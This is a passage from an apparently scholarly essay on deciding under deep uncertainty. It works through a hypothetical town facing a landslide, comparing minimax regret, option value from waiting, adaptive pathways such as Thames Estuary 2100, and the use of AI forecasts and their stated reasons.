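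This seems to be the best form of the rule for a town that is unsure how good its forecast is. The range would be narrow if the forecaster has a good record on similar slopes, and wide otherwise. But the choice of range can determine the result. If the town takes the geologist's 5% and the AI's 30% as its limits, the figures are 95 and 90, and staying wins narrowly.

### Who chooses the futures

A regret table includes only the futures that someone thought to list. If the council removed the two collapses without usable warning because they seemed far-fetched, monitoring would have no regret in any remaining future and the town would stay. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few futures.

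A longer list of possible futures doesn't necessarily help. When a planner is choosing n quantities that can vary continuously, at most n + 1 futures determine the answer. If a town only had to choose the height of a barrier against debris, two futures could determine that height, even from a list of a thousand, and whoever added or removed one of those two could change it.

The rule's ranking of two actions can also change when a third is added. Suppose a developer proposes a resort below the slope that would earn 250 if the slope holds and lose 700 if it collapses. Its largest regret is 600, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But with the resort on the list, the best result if the slope holds is a gain of 250, so the regret of relocating in that case rises from 100 to 350. The largest regret from monitoring is still 300, so the rule now ranks monitoring above relocating. Anderson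 and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. A landowner who opposed relocation could do the same by proposing the resort.

RAND's analysts partly avoid the problem of choosing scenarios in advance. Instead of picking three or four at the outset, they run a plan through hundreds of futures or more and identify the conditions under which it fails. They also often look for actions that do acceptably well in most futures, which makes the result less dependent on a single extreme case. But people still choose which quantities to vary and how far. In the Inland Empire analysis, the number of failures depended on the choice to test only drier futures. That choice was reasonable for a team looking for weaknesses, and anyone could see it and object to it. We probably can't expect more than that from any such choice.

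### Whether probabilities come back unseen

Another problem with counting the futures in which an action does well is that the result depends on how the futures are divided. Suppose the town can accept a regret of up to 50. Relocating now stays within that limit in three of the four futures and monitoring in two, so relocating looks more robust. If someone then splits "no collapse" into a dry decade, a wet decade in which the slope holds, and a slope that creeps a little and stops, relocating stays within the limit in three of six futures and monitoring in four. Monitoring now looks more robust, although nothing about the slope has changed.

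The town counted the futures equally, which in effect gave collapse a probability of 75% on the first list and 50% on the second. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a real problem for robust decision making. Saying that an action does well across more of the possible futures requires a way to measure "more", and the measure behaves like a probability spread evenly over them. A method meant for people who can't agree on probabilities would then be assigning them implicitly.

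Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, in which analysts count probability assignments instead of futures and ask whether an action has an acceptable expected result under most of the assignments that the evidence allows. If the evidence is too thin for any single assignment to be correct, counting them doesn't mean giving each a chance of being the true one. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this works, partly because writers in the field often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures directly, since exactly one future will happen.

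Minimax regret avoids the counting problem, because splitting one future into two doesn't change the largest regret. But the town still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. It will leave out a meteorite strike and include a late collapse without warning, and the only possible reason is that the strike is much less likely.

Climate scientists have had a similar argument. When a group writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produced new emissions scenarios in 2000, others pressed for probabilities or at least a most likely case. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* recounts that the group refused, arguing that such figures would mislead when societies react to what they expect. That reason is weaker for a slope, because a forecast doesn't change the slope itself, though it can affect whether people drain it. If the town is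 going to judge likelihoods anyway, it should do so openly, and a scored AI forecast is one of the better sources it could use.

### Futures written by language models

Planners have usually developed their scenarios in workshops, which have time for only a few. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) puts the usual number at three to five narratives, shaped by the biases of the experts in the room. RAND hopes that computers can serve as a "prosthesis for the imagination" and sees a possible role for AI in this. A language model could easily suggest ways for the town's monitoring to fail. A fire might destroy the trees that hold the soil, the storm that moves the slope might also cut power to the sensors, or residents might ignore a third alarm after two false ones.

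Somebody must then turn such suggestions into a model that can run. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant do this from plain-language descriptions of two hypothetical problems, one about pollution in a lake and one about a wind-power producer's bids in an electricity market. It identified the main quantities, suggested how different parties might see the problem and wrote working code that was acceptable after a few rounds of human correction. The lake problem is a standard test with published code, so it may well have been in the model's training data. The researchers chose the electricity problem partly to avoid this. For a small town that could never hire a team like RAND's, this help may be more useful than the extra futures.

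*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. Ross and Ross had one model play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each, which makes more than 14 million combinations, and scored how each state would help or hinder the others. A simulation then produced pathways and tested them with random shocks. A critic can use the transcripts, which total over 250,000 words, to trace any score to the argument behind it, which is rarely possible with a workshop.

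Those shocks disturb the relationships the panel agreed on, and Ross and Ross acknowledge that their method doesn't model breaks that change how a system works. A much wetter winter on the slope would be one of those shocks. An earthquake that opened a new fracture would change how the slope behaves, and a town relying on this method could miss that change.

A simulated panel may also contain less disagreement than it appears to. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, descriptions of 2,368 people with economic expertise and had it answer the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each of them. It was about as accurate as the human panel, but the standard deviation of its inflation forecasts for the following year was typically 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 for the humans. Removing the descriptions made no measurable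 difference to accuracy. Newer models may vary more, and asking for forecasts is different from asking for as many different futures as possible. Still, a town that consulted fifty simulated geologists could easily get the same view from all of them.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) provides some evidence about the quality of AI-generated scenarios, in this case about the risks of using AI agents at work. Forty-five workers rated scenarios written for their own occupations, giving them 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. A language model rated all 8,356 scenarios as even more plausible but much less original, at 1.80. Plausible, familiar scenarios make a good checklist, but they help less with failures that experienced people have also overlooked.

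Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid language models for this job, partly because the stories these models produce read smoothly but often contain contradictions. Their program searches through every sequence of events that a set of written rules allows, up to a limit. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, and allowing up to five events, it found eight narratives, which included all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. A version for shipping found both the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Because the researchers published this in 2026, they could have written the rules knowing which events they needed to cover, so it is weak evidence that the program would have found the same wars in 2021. The search is also complete only with respect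 to its rules, which a person has to write.

The town could reasonably use a language model to propose futures and a physical model of the slope to simulate them, then ask its geologist and oldest residents what is missing. Their review matters most if the same AI system also produced the forecast. Suppose an abandoned mine under the slope is recorded only in a box of papers at the town hall. The system would have left the mine out of its 30% forecast and would probably leave it out of the futures too, so the town's plan could pass every test and still fail because of the mine.

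## The case for delaying commitment until more is known

The box of papers about the abandoned mine would be very useful to the town if someone opened it before the move, but of little use afterwards. The case for delay rests on this difference. A town that stays for now can still leave later, but relocating costs 100 whatever anyone finds out afterwards. People who favor delay may accept the 30% forecast and still argue for waiting, if the town will know more next year and the risk in the meantime is small.

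### Why waiting has a value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay irreversible land development. The economist Claude Henry published the same result that year. It applies even to a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose the town waits a year and the slope holds that long. Let X be the loss from staying on after that, which will turn out to be either 400 or 0. If the town still doesn't know which, it can only compare 100 with the average of X and take the smaller. Its cost is min(100, E[X]), where E stands for the average over the possibilities. If it has found out, it pays the smaller of 100 and the actual X in each case, and its average cost is E[min(100, X)]. These are related by

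E[min(100, X)] ≤ min(100, E[X]),

because a town that knows X could always ignore the knowledge and do what it would have done anyway. The left side is strictly smaller if at least one possible finding would change the decision for the better.

A town that has already moved can't use what it later learns about X. The prospect of learning X therefore lowers the cost of waiting but not the cost of relocating now, and a planner who uses only today's average for X overestimates the cost of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a notional tax on the irreversible action, set to lead such a planner to the right choice. The tax doesn't rule the action out, since Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which the decider then weighs against its costs in the usual way.

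### What a year is worth to the town

Suppose 2 of the 30 percentage points of risk fall in the first year, and that monitoring then reveals whether the slope will fail later. If the town waits, it has a 2% chance of losing 400 and a 28% chance of having to relocate for 100. In the other 70% of cases it stays and pays nothing. Ignoring the price of the instruments, the expected cost is

0.02 × 400 + 0.28 × 100 = 36.

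If the town waited a year and learned nothing, it would still want to relocate, because the chance of collapse would then be 0.28/0.98, or about 29%, which is above the action threshold of 25%. The expected cost of waiting and then relocating would be 0.02 × 400 + 0.98 × 100 = 106.

| | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Relocate now | 100 |
| Never relocate | 120 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then relocate | 106 |
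| Wait a year, learn, and relocate only if the slope will fail | 36 |

Learning is worth 70, the difference between 106 and 36. It saves the town the 100 for relocating in the 70% of cases where the slope holds, whereas without it the town would relocate in every case where it survived the first year. Waiting without learning loses 6, because people face a year of risk and then move anyway, so the net gain from waiting and learning is 64.

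### Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value

Economists have named both the 70 and the 64 but have often confused them. The 70 is the quasi-option value, the value of what the town can learn by waiting to commit. The 64 is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied investment by firms. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the observation that firms usually can't recover the money they invest but can often choose when to invest it.

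Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the Dixit–Pindyck value. Quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting. The Dixit–Pindyck value is how much better the decider can do when they can wait and learn than when they must act now or never. The town's now-or-never choices cost 100 and 120, and its best plan with waiting and learning costs 36, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 100 − 36 = 64.

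The Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use. If it is positive, the town should wait, and if it is zero, the town can compare acting now with never acting. A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself show that the town should wait. If 25 of the 30 points fell in the first year, waiting would cost 105 with the instruments and 120 without them, so the quasi-option value would be 15. But the town should still relocate now, because that costs only 100, and the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero.

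Some writers use the terms differently. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting compared with the better of the two immediate choices, which for the town is 64. To interpret an "option value" for a real decision, a reader needs to know which comparison produced it.

Waiting can be right even when acting now is better than never acting. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, for an average gain of 1. An investor who waits to learn the return will invest only if it is 4. This yields a gain of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average before allowing for the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the value of the gain by more than a third.

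The town's 64 is large because the example assumes perfect monitoring at no cost. Estimates from real decisions are scarce and inconsistent. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary problems of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to people in other countries. It also describes a survey of 158 people on cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. On average, the compensation they implicitly wanted for committing immediately, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. This shows that some people care a lot about keeping a choice open, but not that the information would be worth that much to them.

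### When the warning is unreliable

Suppose the instruments are right 80% of the time, both when the slope will fail and when it will hold, and the town relocates if they indicate a collapse.

| After the town decides to wait | Probability | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse in the first year | 2% | 400 | 8 |
| Correct warning, town relocates | 22.4% | 100 | 22.4 |
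| False warning, town relocates | 14% | 100 | 14 |
| Missed collapse | 5.6% | 400 | 22.4 |
| Correct all-clear | 56% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 66.8, so waiting still saves 33.2 compared with relocating now, about half as much as with perfect instruments. If the instruments are right with probability r and the town follows them, waiting costs 190 − 154r, which is better than relocating now when r is above about 58%. Below about 55%, the instruments are no use to the town, because the chance of collapse would be above 25% even after an all-clear, and the town would relocate whatever the reading.

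Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves a general version of this. Epstein calls one source of information more informative than another if everyone would do at least as well with it, whatever decision they face. When there are only two choices and one is irreversible, anyone who should wait for a less informative source should also wait for a more informative one, because better information improves the expected result of waiting and doesn't change the expected result of committing now. So a town that should wait for the 80% instruments should also wait for 90% instruments, if they arrive at the same time.

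### When the case for waiting weakens

Waiting is irreversible too if the slope collapses in the meantime. If a share f of the ten-year probability of 0.30 falls in the first year, waiting for perfect information costs

400f + 100(0.30 − f).

Here f is a probability, so 2 points means f = 0.02. The cost reaches 100 when f is about 0.23, so waiting is no longer worthwhile once about 23 of the 30 points fall in the first year. With the 80% instruments, the limit is about 16 points. The ten-year forecast doesn't show how the risk is spread over time, so the town would have to ask for that separately.

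Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a principle of paying a premium to freeze the status quo and keep flexibility while new information comes in. In the town, freezing the status quo would not necessarily keep flexibility, because people on several streets live under an unstable slope and could lose their chance to leave.

Delay can also do harm even if no disaster happens in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes losing benefits gradually from missing the opportunity altogether. If relocating the town cost 200 next year instead of 100, waiting for perfect information would cost 64, still less than moving now. But if someone else bought the only suitable site during that year, the town couldn't act on what it learnt, and its expected cost would be 120. A commander considering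 a strike may lose the opportunity within minutes if the target is about to move. Doctors considering whether to withdraw life support are often in a better position to wait, because they can usually still withdraw it next week and may learn from how the patient responds, although continued treatment may cause suffering.

The case for delay also depends on learning something in the meantime. The OECD is clear that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. A council that puts off the decision but never buys the instruments takes the loss of 6 without getting any of the 70.

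Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann discuss oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. In such cases, the value of information is a reason to start. Fisher and Hanemann doubt that this is typical of environmental decisions, since biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. When learning does require acting, they say, the important question is how much action is needed. If the town doubts that people could make a living on the new site, a few volunteer families could move there first to find out.

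### More than two levels of commitment

The result is less general when the decision-maker can choose how much to commit. Epstein found that it still holds for a planner who can pave any share of some farmland now and more later, but cannot turn road back into fields. The more the planner expects to learn, the less they should pave now.

The case for delaying commitment doesn't always hold. In Epstein's model, someone divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and learns something about the return on savings before the second period's decision. Money spent can't be recovered, so delaying commitment means saving more at first. The prospect of information does lead people who are fairly relaxed about uneven spending to save more. But people who strongly prefer steady spending save less, because they expect to manage their later savings better and so can afford to spend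 more now.

Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that orders machines first and hires workers after learning more about the price of its product. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that a small order isn't always the flexible choice. A firm with few machines can still expand by hiring if workers can easily do the work of machines, but otherwise it needs more machines to raise its output. They show that the prospect of learning does favour the flexible choice when flexibility means the range of output the firm can still reach. They accept the saver as a real exception but consider it a special case.

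The principle of choosing the flexible option until more is known still holds, but it is harder to apply because a town must first work out which option is flexible. Suppose an evacuation road would cost 10 and would save 150 in any collapse that gave a few hours' notice. With a 30% chance of collapse, the road is worth 45 if every collapse gives notice and nothing if none does. Better warnings are therefore a reason to build the road now, even though the town can't get the money back.

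The classic two-choice result assumes that reversal is impossible. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) replaces that assumption with an adjustment cost that rises smoothly, and shows that the prospect of future information can then favor either more or less commitment today. Even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest, the effect depends on fine details of how the cost rises, which nobody is likely to know. Most actions that institutions call irreversible, including relocation, have adjustment costs of this kind. The two-choice result is a good reason to include waiting among the options, but the town has to calculate for its own case whether waiting is best and how much to commit in the meantime.

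### Turning delay into a plan

A council that delays without deciding what it is waiting for may delay indefinitely. Adaptive pathways planning avoids this. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be good enough. They then arrange the measures into possible sequences and choose in advance the observable conditions, called triggers, that will start each next step. A trigger has to come early enough to complete that step before the current measure fails. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the Dutch government uses this approach for flood risk and water security, and regional flood managers in New Zealand have used it for a long-term plan.

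Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods, is a leading example of delaying commitment. The plan, which the British government approved in 2012, assumes that the sea will rise 90 cm by 2100 but can adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 metres (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). Work could therefore start before anyone had settled which figure was right.

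The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, closes when a high tide threatens to overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, it will have to close more often unless somebody raises those walls. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, gives the limit as an average of 50 closures a year. Beyond that, engineers would have too little time for maintenance and the Barrier would become less reliable. The Barrier could therefore become inadequate well before any tide was high enough to come over it.

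The plan fixes how high each set of walls must eventually be but lets the dates change. Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how many people live behind them. If projections of sea-level rise increase, it can bring the deadlines forward or, if the increase is large, switch to a different sequence of measures. The 2021 review found that the sea in the estuary had risen by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018.

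The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the plan's first full update moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency still expects to need an upgraded or new barrier by 2070, but it must now choose one by 2040 instead of 2050 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also allows 10 to 15 years, up from 5, for planning the higher walls downstream. The agency has less time to wait before committing, partly because the work takes longer than planners had thought.

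The agency has kept every option for the Barrier open, partly because the options now look much closer to one another in costs and benefits than they did in 2012. That is a good reason to wait, since choosing early would gain little and new evidence could easily change how the options rank.

Suppose a sea wall has 15 cm to spare and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 1.4 mm a year, the wall lasts about 107 years, and at 3.6 mm a year it lasts about 42. The replacement has to start before the remaining margin falls below the lead time multiplied by the rate of rise, which is 4.2 cm at the slower rate and 10.8 cm at the faster one. A planner who doesn't know which rate will continue should probably use 10.8 cm as the trigger. If the slower rate returns, the replacement will be ready decades early, which wastes some money but doesn't cause flooding.

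It's too early to judge whether the Thames plan has worked, since its largest decision is still years away. So far it has shown that an institution can bring its own deadlines forward when the evidence changes. The plan depends on other owners acting when a deadline arrives, because the Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences.

The town could plan the same way. It might start with instruments, drains and a rule about sleeping elsewhere on wet nights, then move the school and the lowest street, and relocate everyone only if those measures were about to fail. Suppose full relocation takes two years, and slopes like this one tend to collapse within a year of reaching a speed of 10 cm a year. Relocation triggered at that speed would start too late, so the town would have to set a lower trigger, perhaps 3 cm a year, and accept a greater chance of relocating unnecessarily.

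### An AI forecast as a trigger

The Environment Agency already uses forecasts in this way, since its deadlines depend on projected sea levels as well as measured ones. The town could rerun its AI forecast every month for a few dollars and agree in advance on the probability at which it would act. Unlike a single movement threshold, the forecaster could combine the instrument readings with the weather outlook and news of similar slopes.

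The 25% action threshold is the wrong level for this, because it applies to a choice between relocating now and never. Let p be the total chance of collapse and f the chance of a collapse before the next reading, and suppose that reading will settle the matter. Waiting for it costs an extra 300 if the slope collapses first and saves 100 if the slope never collapses. The town should relocate now if 300f is greater than 100(1 − p), or

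f > (1 − p) / 3.

At a total probability of 30%, the trigger is a 23% chance of collapse before the next reading. At 90%, it is about 3%, because the town will almost certainly have to move anyway and gains little by waiting. If the next reading won't be conclusive, waiting is worth less and the trigger should be lower. The town therefore needs a short-term forecast as well as the ten-year one. Short-term forecasts are also closer to the questions AI forecasters have a track record on, and the town would know within weeks whether each one had come true.

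If a noisy forecast is repeated often enough, it will eventually cross almost any threshold for action. Suppose the danger never changes, but random variation between runs pushes one reading in fifty over the threshold. Over ten years of monthly readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91%. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts this to about 5% but delays action by a month. The 5% figure assumes that errors are unrelated from one month to the next, which may not be true. If the system finds the same mistaken news story every month, the second reading adds almost no evidence.

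The forecast could also rise too late. If it depends on published reports, it may not change until weeks after the geologist has seen the cracks widen, and the town would do better to act on the geologist's measurements directly. If the town asks for the chance that a collapse will kill people, the forecaster may give a low figure because it has read the town's plan and predicts that everyone will leave in time. The town would then stay because the figure was low, even though the figure assumed an evacuation. Asking only about the chance that the slope will collapse mostly avoids this problem, though the answer would still depend on whether the forecaster predicted that the town would install drains.

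People with something to gain could also interfere. A landowner who knew the trigger could publish reassuring reports for the system to find, or alarming ones if they owned the new site. The company that runs the forecaster may also replace the model, which could raise the figure from 15% to 35% overnight even though the slope hasn't moved. The town could guard against this by running the old and new versions side by side for a few months, if the company still offers the old one.

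A forecast alone is therefore safer as a trigger for steps the town can reverse. If the figure jumps, people can sleep elsewhere for a week while somebody inspects the slope, and a false alarm means a few uncomfortable nights. Before spending 100 on a move it can't undo, the town would want to know whether a new crack or a new version of the model caused the jump.

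## The case for demanding reasons as well as a probability

A probability on its own doesn't show why a forecast has changed. Some people conclude that no institution should take an irreversible action unless it has reasons as well as a probability. A geologist wants reasons in order to catch mistakes, a family that would have to leave wants the decision justified, and a mayor may want to understand the danger well enough to plan for it.

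### Reasons as protection against mistakes

Supporters of full deference think a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange instead defends a total-evidence view, in which the output is one more reason alongside the user's own, though often a weighty one. On this view, the council would consider the system's 30% together with the cracks, the rainfall records and the geologist's 5%.

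Lange objects to full deference mainly because it leaves people with nothing to reason from. A patient can often reconstruct roughly why a doctor reached a diagnosis, but a doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system gives up their own medical reasoning and gets only a conclusion. A good average record can also lead users to assume that the system already accounts for whatever they know. A clerk who has seen the papers about the abandoned mine might say nothing, thinking that such an accurate system must have accounted for the mine.

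An AI system's mistakes may also be harder to notice than a human expert's. Lange points out that people hesitate, contradict themselves or visibly break the rules of their profession, while many AI systems give no such signs. AI systems also increasingly choose what people read, which can reinforce their authority by shaping the evidence people would use to judge them. Specialists who always defer to AI may lose the skill needed to spot an error, though Lange presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

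The point about missing signs of failure is less convincing for AI forecasters than for systems such as X-ray classifiers. Forecasters can list their sources and open questions, and running one several times can reveal uncertainty that isn't visible in a single answer, as it did in the WorldAtlas case.

Lange's rule is closer to deference than "total evidence" suggests, because users still defer by default, with four exceptions, such as a question outside the system's proven area. If no exception applies, an official shouldn't move the 30% towards a hunch. But to tell whether one applies, the official needs some account of where the figure came from. If the forecaster relied on data from tropical hillsides, an alpine town has a reason to doubt the figure.

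Lange argues that justified deference requires at least sustained accuracy in the relevant area, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify, although some narrow medical-imaging systems come close. A good record elsewhere may not be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

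Lange's account of trust agrees with Durán and Jongsma's argument that trust in AI depends on reliable outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency. That seems right when a system has been scored on thousands of cases very similar to the next one. No forecaster has such a record for slope collapses over a ten-year period, so the town has to base some of its trust on the reasons given for the forecast.

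### What a government owes the people it moves

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a government must explain a probability it acts on, even though someone giving odds on a horse race needn't explain them. Narayanan and Kapoor say a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the need for justification is greater when a policy is burdensome, and greater still when the burdens fall unevenly. On this view, the government owes a family reasons for taking its home, even if the family accepts that the forecaster is usually right.

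They don't apply this to private decisions. On their argument, the family could leave because of an unexplained 30% forecast, but the council couldn't force it out on the same basis.

Their example is the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate uses how often similar events have happened, as when an insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers. A deductive estimate uses a model of how the event would come about. A subjective estimate relies on the forecaster's judgement. Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide.

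Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable past events and no reliable model for estimating the probability of extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

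A good record on other questions can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never reports a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which was better. That assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough. An AI forecaster might make that many forecasts about everyday events, but it could never make that many about extinctions.

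More recent estimates are no easier to reconcile. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. AI forecasters in a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, gave less than 5% for AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high, even though it covers a worse event and a shorter period.

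Tetlock's project also includes questions about smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. People can observe these and may learn something from them about the larger risks, as they do from small asteroids. This could eventually answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but only if minor AI accidents and catastrophic ones have similar causes, which nobody has shown.

A reader commenting on the essay pointed out a weakness in this argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. Their answer is that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to justify the estimate. That rule is reasonable for censorship or confiscation, but it fits the town less well. A council that refuses to fund a move restricts nobody, but residents may die because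 of the refusal, so the council owes them reasons for thinking the slope is safe enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have withdrawn the argument. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, they still expected its effects to be gradual. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They don't revisit extinction probabilities in any of their four theses. They want society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks, which fits the 2024 essay's advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

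The risk that the slope will collapse is much more like the risk of an asteroid strike than the risk of extinction by AI, because other slopes have collapsed and engineers can model this one. The council can probably give residents a justification they can examine, even if some remain unconvinced.

### What the deciders learn by forecasting

Even if the council received a perfect forecast with a full explanation, its members would not have worked anything out for themselves. Harford compares this with asking a language model for an essay. However good the essay is, the person who asked for it has missed the thinking that comes from drafting and redrafting. Scenario planning, like drafting, is valuable because it makes people think, in this case by bringing experts and decision-makers together to consider what might happen.

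The best evidence for this is an experiment by Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes how they recruited people for a forecasting tournament lasting several months, then randomly assigned some of them to a group that did no forecasting. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate political views and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists. Harford suggests this is because forecasters soon find out how little they can explain, as people do when asked how a flush toilet works, and because they have to consider seriously how they might be wrong.

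This would help a council that is split between the geologist's 5% and the AI's 30%. But the experiment measured political attitudes, not the quality of decisions, and it took months. It also doesn't show that people who forecast together produce a more accurate probability than the AI.

The council may gain most by noticing that it has asked the wrong question. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners hadn't thought seriously about whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. A council working through how the slope might fail could discover that the school's only exit crosses the path of the debris, which matters whether the probability of failure is 5% or 30%.

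The town can still use the AI. Each councillor could write down a probability and the main reasons for it, then discuss them with the others before looking at the AI's forecast. That would take an afternoon. Harford concludes only that people should think carefully before handing forecasting over entirely to machines.

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, sees accountability as another reason for practitioners to stay involved. At a June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Kayyem wanted predictive tools to guide officials up to the decision, but also wanted "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made". Lange reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that somebody must be able to notice when the system is outside its proven area. A named official who must answer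 for the relocation has a strong incentive to ask for reasons, but may lack the time or knowledge to judge them.

### Reasons that people can check

Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification. The reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its number, partly because the final number may be calculated from several runs. If the developer averages five runs and then applies a statistical correction, the town's 30% might have started as a 36% average of runs that each gave different reasons, and no single run's explanation would account for the final figure.

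People have a similar problem. At the Harvard Kennedy School panel, Tetlock said that we often predict badly and are very confident in the explanations we construct afterwards. The geologist's sincere account of how they arrived at 5% may be no more faithful than the AI's.

The town can partly get round this by asking for statements it can test, whether or not they produced the number.

| Reason given for the 30% | What the town can do with it |
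|---|---|
| Of 40 cracked slopes in the region, 12 collapsed within ten years | Count them, and see whether they resemble this slope |
| A survey found a weak layer 12 metres down | Read the survey, or drill |
| The figure assumes that nobody installs drains | Have an engineer assess drains, and request a forecast that includes them |
| The overall picture suggests an elevated risk | Nothing |

Suppose the geologist finds that four of the 40 slopes were cuttings beside a new road, and that all four collapsed. Without them, the base rate is 8 out of 36, or 22%, which is below the 25% threshold for relocating now rather than never. Someone who saw only the 30% probability couldn't have found this.

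Causal assumptions are easy to overlook. A forecast of deaths from a collapse may be low only because the forecaster assumes an evacuation. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point about an asteroid that everyone expects governments to divert.

The town can also test whether a stated reason affects the forecast. It could remove the survey from the evidence and rerun the system several times, since single runs vary. If the average stays at 30%, the survey probably had little effect, regardless of the explanation. If it drops to 15%, the forecast depends on the survey, and the town should make sure the survey is sound. The test doesn't show that the forecast should depend on the survey.

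In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) recommends asking who made a prediction, what data it came from and who benefits if people believe it. A council should ask whether the company selling the forecast also sells monitoring equipment. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it doesn't make the base rate wrong.

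Checkable reasons are good for exposing large errors, such as a bad comparison group or an overlooked mine, but much less useful for finding small ones. Hardly any argument about geology and rainfall could show that the probability is 30% rather than 24%, although the town's choice may depend on the difference. Only a record of scored forecasts on similar questions could support that precision.

### When asking for reasons does harm

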